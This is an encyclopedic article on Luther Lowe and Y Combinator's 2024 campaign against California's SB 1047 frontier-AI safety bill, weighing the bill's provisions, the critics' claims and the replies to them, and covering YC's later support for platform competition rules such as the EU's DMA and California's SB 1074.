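# Luther Lowe and Y Combinator's opposition to California AI regulation

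## Luther Lowe's career and the campaign against SB 1047

Luther Lowe is an American policy advocate who became head of public policy at Y Combinator (YC) in October 2023. YC is a San Francisco startup accelerator that invests in very young companies and coaches their founders. Its alumni include Airbnb, Stripe, Dropbox and DoorDash, and Sam Altman led it before he led OpenAI. In 2024 Lowe organised YC's campaign against Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), a proposal by California state senator Scott Wiener to impose safety requirements on developers of the largest AI models. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

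### From Yelp to Y Combinator

Lowe grew up in Arkansas, the son of teachers, and spent summers in Washington with a grandmother who worked for Senator Robert Byrd and a grandfather who had been an aide to Senator William Fulbright. He traced his "love of David-Goliath fights" to a campaign he led at the College of William & Mary to let students vote in local elections, according to Bloomberg's October 2024 profile, *Startups Get Their Own DC Advocate With Y Combinator's Luther Lowe*.

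Lowe joined Yelp in 2008, when it was a young company that published customers' reviews of local businesses. Yelp complained that Google, which had once tried to buy it, now moved its own restaurant reviews up the page in search results, at the expense of rivals that needed Google to find readers. Competition lawyers call this self-preferencing. Lowe spent more than a decade taking Yelp's case to lawmakers in the United States and Europe. The dispute continued after he left, and Yelp sued Google over local search in August 2024.

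Lowe came to YC through Kim-Mai Cutler, a former journalist and a partner at Initialized Capital, a venture firm Garry Tan had co-founded. According to Axios' *Y Combinator hires Yelp veteran to lead public policy*, Cutler introduced Lowe to Tan, and the two spent time together during a trip to Congress in November 2022. Tan, by then YC's chief executive, wanted the accelerator involved in politics. When he announced the job, he told young companies, "You may not be interested in politics, but politics is interested in you." Most such companies could use help with government, but they can rarely pay for lobbyists.

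The appointment was somewhat awkward because many startups hope to sell themselves to Google, Meta or Amazon, and Lowe was best known for attacking Google. He admitted to Axios that many venture capitalists "don't want to bite the hand that feeds them", but denied any conflict between his old work and his new employer. He expected to work on AI and on access to talent and markets. He said that his was the first role to represent "the authentic voice of the startups". He also said that some Washington groups claiming to do so were astroturfing, which means presenting a sponsor's campaign as a popular one, but he would not name them.

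YC and several venture capital firms call startups "Little Tech" to distinguish their political interests from those of the largest technology companies. In *Why YC went to DC*, Tan (2024) put the YC community at 11,000 founders and 5,000 startups, and wrote that almost all of the roughly 500 companies YC would fund that year had something to do with AI.

### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have applied to "covered models", which the mid-2024 text defined as models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations and at a cost of at least $100 million. Wiener (2024) wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that no publicly released model had yet used that much computation. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to adopt a written safety protocol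 and build in the ability to shut the model down. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the developer would also have had to assess the risk of catastrophic harm and add reasonable safeguards before release, with outside auditors checking the work. These harms included mass-casualty weapons and attacks on infrastructure. The duties would have applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters, and only the state attorney general could have sued to enforce them. KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that late amendments removed a proposed oversight division and the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported that court orders to stop a practice were still available, and that the final text also covered anyone who spent $10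 million or more modifying a covered model.

### The campaign from June to September 2024

Startups had begun to organise against the bill before YC spoke out. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) reported on 7 June that Chris Lengerich, the founder of Context Fund, had taken his objections to Wiener's office, found the resulting changes inadequate and decided to go public. Partners at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), one of the largest venture capital firms, were also attacking the bill, as was the AI Alliance, a coalition of Meta, IBM and numerous startups. Wiener held a town hall on 30 May to answer critics.

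YC's first public move was a letter on 21 June to Ash Kalra and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's judiciary and privacy committees. The signatories argued that the bill "could gravely harm California's ability to retain its AI talent", and raised fears about liability and prison that Wiener called untrue. *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (Gardiner and Korte, 2024), an edition of Politico's California newsletter, quoted Lowe as saying that the letter had "bubbled up from our community of founders in less than 48 hours" and represented the voice of Little Tech in California. Wiener, whose district includes YC's offices, described the quarrel as one among friends. Ten days later, in a sharper open letter to YC and a16z, he wrote that YC had been among the very first people he consulted, in 2023, and that he was still waiting for its detailed suggestions.

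Reports disagree on how many people signed. Gardiner and Korte counted more than 140 founders. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* gives over 140 companies, Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* (2024) roughly 140 startups, and The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, from August, more than 130 founders. None of the four explains its count. Some reporters may have counted founders and others companies, which would give slightly different totals if two founders of one company signed. The counts could also all be correct, since 140 is more than 130. The signatories make up a little over 1 per cent of the community, which Tan put at 11,000 founders, but many of the rest live outside California or do not work on AI, and the names were collected in only two days.

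Lowe then went through the list of YC companies and asked those the bill might affect to tell the Assembly Judiciary Committee they opposed it. Bloomberg did not report how many did. The bill still passed the committee, and by mid-August it was before the Appropriations Committee.

The campaign's largest event took place at YC's headquarters on 25 July. Lowe invited every AI founder who lived in Wiener's district, and more than 100 founders came to lambast the bill, according to Bloomberg. A San Francisco Chronicle report, republished as GovTech's *Will California's Proposed AI Models Act Stifle Innovation?*, describes a more orderly event. YC had invited Wiener, who spoke from the stage while Tan sat in the front row, and the two did not debate. Jeremy Nixon, who ran a startup called Omniscience AI, asked whether the bill might hold back future model releases, as he said European rules had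 done. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, appeared unannounced. He compared the bill to holding electric motor manufacturers responsible for illegal uses of their motors, and said he would stop making motors under such a rule. Tan said afterwards that he still disagreed with Wiener.

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and Jonathan Kanter, the Justice Department's antitrust chief, also attended. Their presence gave the day some weight, but it was not an endorsement of YC's position. Khan declined to comment on SB 1047 directly. Khan (2024), in *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*, praised open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, but also warned of "a serious risk of bad actors using open models".

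Wiener offered one concession that day, telling the audience he was open to dropping the Frontier Model Division, the proposed regulator. The final bill omitted it. Anthropic, an AI developer, had already made removing the division one of its conditions for supporting the bill, so YC was at most partly responsible for the change.

Lowe wrote a memo about the discussion and had it circulated widely in Sacramento. He had drawn up the guest list by district, and the memo noted that "most of the founders in attendance were constituents of Senator Wiener". It also described them as running AI startups "directly impacted by the proposed legislation". That description is disputed, because Wiener maintained throughout that no startup came near the $100 million threshold.

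The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) records 48 votes to 16, with 15 members not voting, and a Senate vote of 30 to 9 to approve the amended text. The Senate had passed the earlier version by 32 to 1 in May. Opposition had grown over the summer, though all of the bill's opponents were lobbying by then, not only the founders. The founders had aimed their campaign at the Assembly and failed to stop the bill there.

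Lowe urged Tan to send Governor Newsom a letter asking for a veto and explaining why. Tan sent it on 26 September, and Newsom vetoed the bill three days later.

### Whether "grassroots" is the right word

Lowe called the June letter "grassroots," a description that invites some suspicion coming from a professional advocate with a list of 5,000 companies.

There is a reasonable case that Lowe organised opponents of the bill without telling them what to think. Lengerich and others were fighting it weeks before YC took a position, and the founders who came in July asked Wiener their own questions. Startups are small and busy, so they need someone to arrange meetings. Unions and tenants' groups also employ organisers, and few people conclude that their members' opinions are manufactured.

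Lowe's actions count against the claim that the opposition "bubbled up". He picked the companies, chose the committee for them to contact, drew up the guest list, wrote the record of the meeting and prompted the final letter. ITPro also attributes the writing of the June letter to YC itself. YC invests in the companies it was mobilising, so founders had a reason to oblige it. Wiener accused YC and a16z of spreading false claims about the bill to founders, including the claim that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse. If he was right, YC had helped cause the alarm it reported to Sacramento. Founders heard a similar message from Meta, which had far more at stake and, according to the National Organization for Women's *In Dreamforce 'stunt,' Newsom signs AI bills to rein in election misinformation*, hosted events to rally San Francisco startups against the bill.

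The opposition among founders looks real, and "grassroots" describes it well enough as of early June. From 21 June onward, the campaign was more like the work of a trade association with willing members. YC put its name to the letter and hosted the event openly, so this was not astroturf in the sense Lowe had used in 2023.

### The reasons in Newsom's veto message

Newsom (2024) objected that by "focusing only on the most expensive and large-scale models", SB 1047 could give the public a false sense of security, when "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". YC had the opposite complaint, that a law aimed at the largest companies would end up hurting small ones. A legislator who took Newsom's objection at face value would write a bill that covered more startups.

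Other passages come closer to YC's case. Newsom wrote that the bill ignored whether a system operates in a high-risk setting or makes critical decisions. This is close to Ng's point about electric motors, that regulation should cover uses rather than the technology itself. Newsom also worried about curtailing innovation, called adaptability "critical" and questioned cost and computation as a basis for regulation. YC's letter had also questioned the 10^26 threshold, because the technology was still changing. Bloomberg judged that the message included many of the concerns aired at Lowe's event, including the bill's inflexibility. That is fair on inflexibility, but "many" is generous, because the message contains nothing about startups, open-source models, perjury or developers' liability, which were central to the founders' case. Newsom also wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and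 that a California-only approach might well be warranted.

Newsom's wording most closely matches that of a different set of critics, eight California Democrats in Congress led by Zoe Lofgren, who had written to him on 15 August. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their argument that methods for managing AI risk were "still in their infancy" and that the bill neglected "demonstrable AI risks" such as misinformation and deepfakes. Newsom wrote of "a technology still in its infancy" and "demonstrable risks to public safety", and listed misinformation and deepfakes among the current risks that other bills addressed. These are stock phrases, so the overlap proves little, but it is greater than any overlap with YC's wording.

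Comparing texts helps only if the veto message gave Newsom's real reasons, which supporters of the bill doubted. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a blog post drawing on anonymous sources in the pro-bill camp, argues that nobody on either side wanted the bill rejected for sparing small models. Opponents had demanded assurances that small developers would be exempt, and supporters had gladly given them. The post is partisan, and one of its sources offered a more charitable explanation, that Newsom wanted to regulate applications instead of models. Still, the argument is strong, because few of the bill's prominent opponents had asked for wider coverage.

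### How much Y Combinator's campaign counted

Lowe told Bloomberg, referring to the veto, "I like to think we had a big impact on that." The profile's independent support for his claim comes from Nichole Rocha, a tech policy advocate at Rocha Public Affairs who had followed the bill closely. She considered YC's campaign particularly influential. She said large companies fight bills all the time, but she had never before seen the startup community join in. Her comments are stronger evidence that the campaign was unusual than that it influenced Newsom, since she did not point to anything that happened in the governor's office.

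The timing makes it less likely that Tan's letter was decisive. In May Newsom had already warned an AI symposium about the danger "if we over regulate". On 17 September, nine days before Tan wrote, he voiced concern about the bill's "chilling effect", according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). Tan had used the same phrase on X in June, but so had a16z in its own open letter, as quoted by Goldman (2024) in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), a Politico analysis, ranked the veto among Newsom's least surprising decisions. However, the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) quoted Newsom as saying, days before the veto, that with such a bill "it depends on who the last person on the call was". If he meant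 it, a letter in the final week could have mattered, as could any other late appeal.

Many other people were in a position to influence Newsom. Nancy Pelosi, who is close to him, came out against SB 1047. OpenAI, Meta and Google also opposed it, and Meta and Google together spent nearly $800,000 in the first half of 2024 lobbying the state on the bill and dozens of other measures. According to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, a16z hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of the governor, as a lobbyist. The investor Ron Conway had given more than $100,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021. Astral Codex Ten lists Conway first among the people to whom the governor owed favours, followed by Tan and the investor Reid Hoffman. Any influence Tan had through such favours would rest on his standing as a wealthy figure in San Francisco politics and owe little to Lowe's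 founders.

Opponents of the bill also credited many people for the campaign against it. In *A victory for innovation and open source*, Ng thanked Martin Casado of a16z first, then Lengerich, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and others, and Tan for having "organized the startup accelerator Y Combinator against the bill". His list did not include Lowe.

Cutler also supports YC's account in part. She told Politico that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill facing "that much organized local opposition", let alone opposition from the industry behind the biggest swings in the state's income tax receipts. She knew San Francisco politics well, but she had also introduced Lowe to Tan. Her explanation is still plausible, and it suggests that YC most likely helped by adding more than a hundred local founders to the opposition, which made it harder to present the bill's opponents as a handful of giant companies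 protecting themselves. If that gave Newsom political cover, he did not use it in his veto message, which never mentioned startups.

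## The claims in Y Combinator's letter and the replies

YC and its co-signatories published their letter on 21 June 2024, the day after the Assembly amended SB 1047. The amendments rewrote several clauses that the letter attacked, so testing its claims fairly requires both the 5 June text and the amended one. According to ITPro, the signatories welcomed the changes made so far but kept their "core concerns". The claims are from YC and the founders who signed. Lowe promoted the letter, but his quoted remarks were about who had signed it, not these provisions.

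Wiener answered on 1 July in his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. a16z replied on 2 August with a 14-page legal letter that made the firm's own case but not YC's (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024).

### Liability for misuse

YC began by arguing that people who misuse large language models are to blame for that misuse, not "the developers who create them", as quoted by Silicon Republic.

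The bill did require developers' safety protocols to give "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and it barred developers from releasing a model that posed such a risk. Under the 5 June text, a court could fine a violator up to 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For the cheapest model the bill covered, the maximum fines were $10 million and then $30 million.

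Wiener replied that developers of every size could already be sued under tort law, which lets any injured party seek damages for foreseeable harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. He called the bill's liability much narrower, because only the attorney general could sue, and only if a developer had neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe had followed. However, the bill's text did not require a catastrophe. A court could issue orders after ordinary property damage or an "imminent risk or threat to public safety", and the clause on fines required no harm.

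Andreessen Horowitz objected that existing liability was limited, since contracts between developers and users often bar negligence claims for purely financial loss. This is true but hardly relevant to the harms in the bill. People injured in a chemical attack have lost more than money, and few would have a contract with the developer. The firm's stronger argument was that the protocols, audits and fines were new. The bill also stated that its duties added to those in other laws.

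SB 1047 therefore added liability only for companies above the threshold, so a small startup below it had the same exposure to lawsuits over misuse with or without the bill. It was unsettled how far courts would hold any developer responsible for a criminal's use of its model, and YC was entitled to argue that developers should not be held responsible.

### The perjury claim

The letter's most contested claim was that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". It referred to a yearly certificate that a covered developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign under penalty of perjury. The certificate had to describe the model's possible dangerous capabilities and the risk that the safety protocol would be insufficient. The fear of jail may have come from officers having to swear to these predictions.

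Wiener explained that perjury requires a person to state under oath something they know to be false. A person does not commit perjury by making an honest forecast that turns out wrong, or because the model later causes harm. Andreessen Horowitz conceded that he was "generally correct" but said the standard in California was wilfulness, meaning that the person knows the facts and is willing to commit the act. The firm worried that officers would have to judge which risks to list and could be prosecuted for leaving one out. Their lawyers would then advise them to list every risk, which would make the certificates less informative.

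The point about padded certificates is plausible, but YC's claim was still false. Even on a16z's account of the law, officers must know the relevant facts, and a person who failed to anticipate a misuse did not know about it. Of the letter's claims, this was the one most likely to frighten a founder. Wiener called it a "scare tactic", though he slightly overstated it in his own heading, which described YC as claiming that the bill "will" send developers to jail.

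One change did support YC's argument. The 5 June text let developers claim an exemption for models they judged harmless, and protected those who made a "good faith error" in doing so. The 20 June amendments removed the exemption and, with it, this protection. A founder comparing the two versions might have been alarmed by the loss, although perjury law already protected honest mistakes.

### The threshold and ordinary software

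YC argued that 10^26 operations was a poor threshold because the technology was still changing and the number might not reflect what future models could do. Wiener conceded more to this objection than to any other. He wrote, "I can understand this concern," but defended the figure as a clear way to exclude models that testing had shown to be incapable of catastrophic harm.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shared YC's doubt about the bill's compute threshold. In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), its analysis for the 18 June hearing, the committee accepted that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be dangerous and that models trained with 10^26 might prove harmless. The European Union had set a comparable threshold ten times lower, at 10^25. Carnegie Endowment (2025) used SB 1047 to illustrate the weaknesses of regulating by model and proposed regulating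 by company instead. California's next frontier AI law kept 10^26 in its definition of a frontier model, but the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* describes a duty to review that definition every year.

YC was right, then, that computing power is a rough proxy for danger. But that doesn't mean the threshold would have come to cover small companies. Whatever happened to computing prices, a new model would have been covered only if it also cost more than $100 million, adjusted for inflation, to train. Suppose 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million. If prices halve, a 10^26 model costs $50 million and isn't covered, so a developer has to use more than 2 × 10^26 operations to be covered. If prices double, $100 million buys only 5 × 10^25 operations, which is below the computing threshold, so that model isn't covered either.

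This safeguard was only weeks old. Until 5 June the bill had no cost test, and it also covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. As training became more efficient, that clause could have covered models that cost much less to train, so founders who had read the spring version had good reason to worry.

Opponents disagreed about the effect of falling computing prices. In a letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024), a coalition complained that a rival who trained a similar model six months later might face "no regulation at all". Andreessen Horowitz thought the bill was virtually certain to cover many startups soon, because computer chips were steadily improving. The coalition was right about a model of any given size, since cheaper computing takes it out of the bill's scope. The venture firm also cited three existing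 models above 3 × 10^25 operations as evidence of the bill's reach, but that figure applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. Its point about money was better, because several startups it had funded had raised well over $100 million to train models, and the bill did not exempt young companies. Wiener's assurance that startups were not covered was true of almost any company YC would fund, but a startup with enough money could have been covered.

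YC also warned that courts could apply the bill to "even pedestrian software", such as Google's search algorithm or a social media feed. The bill's definition of artificial intelligence was broad enough to include both, but its duties applied only to models that passed the computing and cost tests, which ordinary software falls far short of. Wiener added that the bill did not use the term "frontier model". The term did appear in the name of the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, but no duty depended on it.

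The complaint about vagueness was stronger when applied to the duties themselves. YC called the bill's terms "fodder for judges to interpret however they like". Andreessen Horowitz cited "reasonable assurance", which the bill defined only as not meaning full or practical certainty. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Andrew Ng also objected to "unclear requirements". Wiener asked critics to send him better wording.

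### Shutdown and open-weight models

YC wrote that the required shutdown capability and safety evaluations "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". Nobody can switch off a copy of a model running on a stranger's computer, so a developer legally required to do so could never publish the model's weights.

The 5 June text did not require this. It limited the duty to computers held by the developer or the operator of a computing cluster, and excluded models supplied under standard, non-negotiated licences, which include most open licences. The wording was hard to follow, and the 20 June amendments replaced it with a shorter list: the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Wiener said the bill was now "crystal clear" that the duty ended when a model left the developer's possession.

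Andreessen Horowitz noticed that the definition's wording about developer control applied only to derivatives, so a developer might still have to be able to shut down a covered model wherever it was running. The European Audiovisual Observatory summarised the definition the same way. The firm's reading was strained, because the amendments classed every unmodified copy of a covered model, including a downloaded one, as a derivative. Still, the shutdown clause was badly written, though not the ban YC had described, and the final bill added the missing words.

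### A $500,000 fine-tune

The bill's rules on release posed a more serious problem for open-weight models. But in mid-2024 no publicly released model had reached 10^26 operations, so the bill would have imposed nothing on a startup that spent $500,000 fine-tuning an open-weight model, or on the company that trained the original.

The startup might instead fine-tune a later, larger model that the bill does cover. At $1 per 10^18 operations, its budget pays for 5 × 10^23 operations. Under the 20 June text, fine-tuning created a new covered model, and made the fine-tuner responsible for it, only at 3 × 10^25 operations or more, sixty times what the startup could afford. The final bill added a second condition, that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, twenty times the startup's budget.

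Andreessen Horowitz claimed that, in practice, the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model "in any way". This confused the models the bill mentioned with the people it regulated. The bill called a modified copy a "covered model derivative", but it placed the duties on the developer, meaning whoever did the original training or a very large fine-tune. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the August version, confirms that anyone fine-tuning for less than $10 million "has no obligations under the bill".

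Those obligations stayed with the company that trained the original model. Before publishing the weights, it would have had to consider how others might modify the model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that anyone could do this reliably, and its staff wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible." The committee cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process). According to a leaked estimate, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. Yet the bill made the original developer responsible for fine-tuning that used up to almost a third of the computing power needed to train a model at the threshold.

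Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that small companies have access to advanced models because larger companies publish them. If the law held those larger companies liable for misuse by others, Lofgren (2024) wrote, "the natural response from developers will be to stop releasing open-source models." The startup in the example would still have no obligations to the state, but it would have no model to fine-tune.

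Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, repeated that the shutdown duty ended once a developer had released the weights. He did not address the argument about liability. The bill's supporters had a partial answer in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, which stated that a developer could still publish a covered model after testing it and making a reasonable determination about the results.

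That answer works for a model that tests show to be harmless, and the bill was meant to prevent the publication of plainly dangerous ones. Lofgren's objection applies to the models in between, where a company cannot be sure and keeping the weights private is legally safer. Nobody knows how many releases this would have prevented, since the bill never took effect, but her objection was the best argument that SB 1047 would hurt startups. YC's letter came close to making the same argument, but Lofgren explained much more clearly how the harm would happen.

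### Leaving California

YC claimed that companies outside California would be "free from this burden as written", which would create a "massive incentive" to move. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, as the state's data privacy law does. A company that moved its headquarters to Texas but kept selling to Californians would still have to comply.

Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the bill did not contain the words "doing business in California" or require any other link with the state. Courts presume that a state's laws apply only within its borders, so the firm concluded that developers could avoid the bill by moving. It was right about the missing words, but the omission is little support for YC's argument. The bill did not mention headquarters either, and it regulated the release of a model as well as its training. Offering a model to Californians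 is conduct in California even on a narrow reading. A developer might have avoided the duties that applied before training by doing that work elsewhere, but it would have gained nothing by moving only its head office.

A company could have avoided the regulation more reliably by giving up its Californian customers. Lofgren and a16z both noted that Meta had recently withheld an AI model from Europe because of regulation there. The risk of companies withholding models was real, but it differs from the exodus that YC predicted, and leaving a market as large as California is expensive for any company that can afford a $100 million model.

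### What the August amendments changed

The Appropriations Committee passed the bill by 11 votes to 3 on 15 August, and the Assembly amended it four days later, according to FastDemocracy. The table compares the bill as it stood when YC published its letter with the final text.

| Provision | 20 June 2024 | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's certificate | Signed under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance, with no criminal penalty |
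| Regulator | Frontier Model Division, under a five-member board | Existing Government Operations Agency, under a nine-member board |
| Standard for the safety protocol | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Fine-tuning that creates a new covered model | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |
| Models the developer must be able to shut down | "A covered model" | "A covered model controlled by a developer" |
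| Outside audits begin | 2028 | 2026 |

These changes fully resolved the perjury objection and most of the argument about shutdown. "Reasonable care" is the ordinary test in negligence cases, so judges had long experience applying it, though they would still have had to decide what was reasonable for a new technology. The final bill also exempted safety protocols and audit reports from public records requests, which a16z had feared competitors would use to obtain trade secrets.

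Other objections still applied. The computing threshold was still a rough proxy, and officials could still change it starting in 2027, although they could not change the $100 million test. The Frontier Model Division was removed, but its power to revise the threshold passed to the Government Operations Agency. Developers also had to hire auditors two years earlier.

Lofgren's objection also still applied, though less strongly. The final text barred developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or its derivatives would cause or "materially enable" a catastrophe. But it excluded harms to which the developer's release had not materially contributed, and harms based on information an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

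### The missing alternative

More broadly, Wiener complained that YC had criticised the bill without offering a way to improve it. YC's letter asked for "a more balanced approach", and he replied that SB 1047 already was one. He wrote that neither YC nor a16z had "provided a realistic alternative" for reducing the risk of catastrophe.

YC's principle that misusers should be responsible implies an alternative to the bill, which is to rely on laws against misuse. Andreessen Horowitz made this explicit, noting that federal law already prohibits biological weapons and large cyberattacks. But those laws apply to the attacker and do not require anyone to check beforehand whether a model would make an attack easier. Wiener wanted to fill that gap. YC's letter did not propose a way to do so, though opponents of a bill do not have to draft a better one.

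Neither YC nor Lowe appears to have published a point-by-point reply to Wiener's letter, or to have withdrawn the claim about jail.

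## Competition policy and open-weight models

While Lowe was organising founders against SB 1047, he was asking Congress for stricter laws on the largest technology platforms. He defends both campaigns by arguing that a few companies control how startups reach customers and have too much influence over the rules.

### Lowe's argument about large platforms

Lowe gave much of his reasoning in a June 2024 video with Tan, transcribed in Ochtarcus' *Standing Up For Startups*. Most startups find their customers through a search engine or app store that a much larger company owns. If the owner sells a competing product, it can push the startup down the rankings or deny it access to parts of the phone. Lowe called this a "choke point". He objected to companies using a monopoly in search or smartphones to take over "downstream markets", but not to the monopoly itself. He therefore supported two federal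 bills, the Open App Markets Act and the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, the second of which would have restricted self-preferencing. At a StrictlyVC event the same month he mentioned "sherlocking", the industry's name for Apple's practice of adding features that duplicate a small developer's app.

Lowe also told Tan that for about fifteen years only a handful of companies had held "a seat at the table" in Washington. He made the same complaint about "six or so huge companies" when YC joined a lobbying coalition, the American Innovators Network. Companies with that much influence can shape rules to suit themselves, a practice known as regulatory capture.

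Rules can also favour large firms that had no hand in writing them. If a new law cost every company $500,000 a year in lawyers and audits, that would be about as much as YC invests in a new startup, but only 0.0005 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $100 billion. The Little Tech Association, a lobbying group formed in 2026, wants rules under which small teams "aren't crushed by compliance costs built for giants", according to its mission statement, quoted in Silicon Florist's *Tired of Big Tech holding all of the power…?* Tan also argues in *The BASED Act Comes for Big Tech* that "hamfisted regulation" benefits powerful incumbents. The cost argument fits Lowe's position, but it is better credited to Tan and the association, because Lowe's 2024 interviews were about access and influence, not compliance costs.

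Open-weight models matter to this argument because they limit what developers of closed models can charge. If a startup can run a capable free model for the price of the computers, it will pay extra for a closed one only if that model is better or more convenient. Lowe told Tan that he wanted open models to be "safe", and Tan finished the sentence with "Regulated" and "Criminalized". Relying on open models has a weakness, since most are trained by large companies such as Meta and Alibaba, which can stop publishing them whenever it no longer suits their business.

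### Europe's Digital Markets Act

Under ordinary competition law, regulators usually have to prove that a dominant company has harmed competition before they can punish it, which can take years. The European Union fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping results, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine only in 2024. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), adopted in 2022, instead sets rules for the largest platforms in advance. It limits how they can favour their own products and requires them to let other companies' products work with their platforms. The European Commission first applied it to Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft, and later added Booking's travel platform.

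At the StrictlyVC event, Lowe called the DMA imperfect but said Europe was at least trying to curb the worst self-preferencing. In a March 2025 letter that Lowe posted on X, YC asked the White House to support the law. According to TechCrunch's *Y Combinator urges the White House to support Europe’s Digital Markets Act*, YC did not want officials to group the DMA with Europe's other technology laws. Lowe defended the DMA again in the Financial Times that July.

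Tan (2025) gave the most concrete example in *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to senators. A YC startup had built software to detect deepfake voices on phone calls, but iPhones do not let outside apps listen to calls as they happen, so the founders gave up the idea and sold a service to businesses instead. Tan wanted Apple to open up that access and said this did not require breaking up the company. Opening it would create a privacy risk, though, because an app that can listen for fraud can also eavesdrop. Apple might manage that risk by vetting apps, but then it would still decide which apps get access.

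There is some evidence that the DMA has helped small companies. Shane Gill, a co-founder of AltStore, said that his company's alternative app store, AltStore PAL, exists only because of it. *Can Small Tech Survive the Digital Markets Act?* (Tews 2025) argues that the DMA hurts small firms by interfering with the marketplaces they depend on. Google has argued that the DMA failed, since Europe has only four of the world's top 50 technology companies. This is a poor argument, because a law from 2022 cannot have caused a problem that is decades old. Google itself quoted Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, as saying that no EU company worth over €100 billion had been set up from scratch in fifty years.

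Tan overstated the EU's DMA fines when he wrote that they came to €3.77 billion in 2025. Most of that was a €2.95 billion fine on Google under older competition law. The DMA fines that year totaled €700 million, with €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta, and both companies appealed.

### SB 1074, the BASED Act

On 18 March 2026 Wiener, whom YC had fought over SB 1047, introduced a Californian version of these rules. YC and the advocacy group Economic Security California Action co-sponsored the bill, the Blocking Anticompetitive Self-preferencing by Entrenched Dominant platforms (BASED) Act, or SB 1074. It would have applied to platforms with at least 100 million monthly users in the United States whose owners were worth at least $1 trillion. In *SB 1074 (Wiener)* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee expected the bill to cover only Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

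The bill would have banned these companies from ranking their own products above rivals', using sellers' private data to develop competing goods, and making access to a platform depend on buying other services. It would also have required them to give other businesses the same access to operating systems and hardware that their own products had. The bans would have covered chatbots and AI summaries that systematically favoured the owner's products. A company could have defended itself by proving that its conduct was narrowly tailored to help competition and that the benefits clearly outweighed the harm.

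Until 2030, the $1 trillion test would have counted only the value of publicly traded companies, so OpenAI and Anthropic, both private at the time, would have been exempt. In his article promoting the bill, Tan complained that Anthropic had cut off OpenCode, a popular programming tool made by outside developers, but the bill would have done nothing about that.

Anyone injured by a violation of SB 1074 could have sued for triple damages, as could public prosecutors. A violation would also have been a crime, and people who knowingly took part could have gone to prison for up to three years. Judges would have had to decide when a platform put another business at an "unreasonable cost disadvantage". YC had complained in 2024 about jail and vague terms, but it was evidently willing to accept criminal penalties and loose wording when they applied only to the largest companies.

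Tan argued that startups were threatened by overzealous regulation in 2024 and by trillion-dollar companies in 2026. "Both fights protect founders from structural disadvantage," he wrote. His account consistently puts YC on the side of founders, but it does not show that SB 1047 would have disadvantaged them.

Any part Lowe played in SB 1074 is undocumented. The committee's analysis and Economic Security California Action's press release, *New Bill Would Ban Self-Preferencing by Trillion Dollar Big Tech Companies* (2026), credit YC but do not mention him. Tan speaks for YC in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a collection of endorsements from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The other endorsers include Cutler, Kanter and Yelp's chief executive, Jeremy Stoppelman, for whom Lowe used to work. It would be surprising if Lowe, as YC's head of public policy, had no part in a bill so close to his own cause,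 but these connections do not establish what he did.

The Senate Judiciary Committee passed the bill by 8 votes to 1. On 20 April the Senate's privacy committee split 3–3, so the bill did not advance. Wiener said he planned to revive the proposal, according to Axios' *California antitrust bill to rein in Big Tech stalls*.

### The opponents' case

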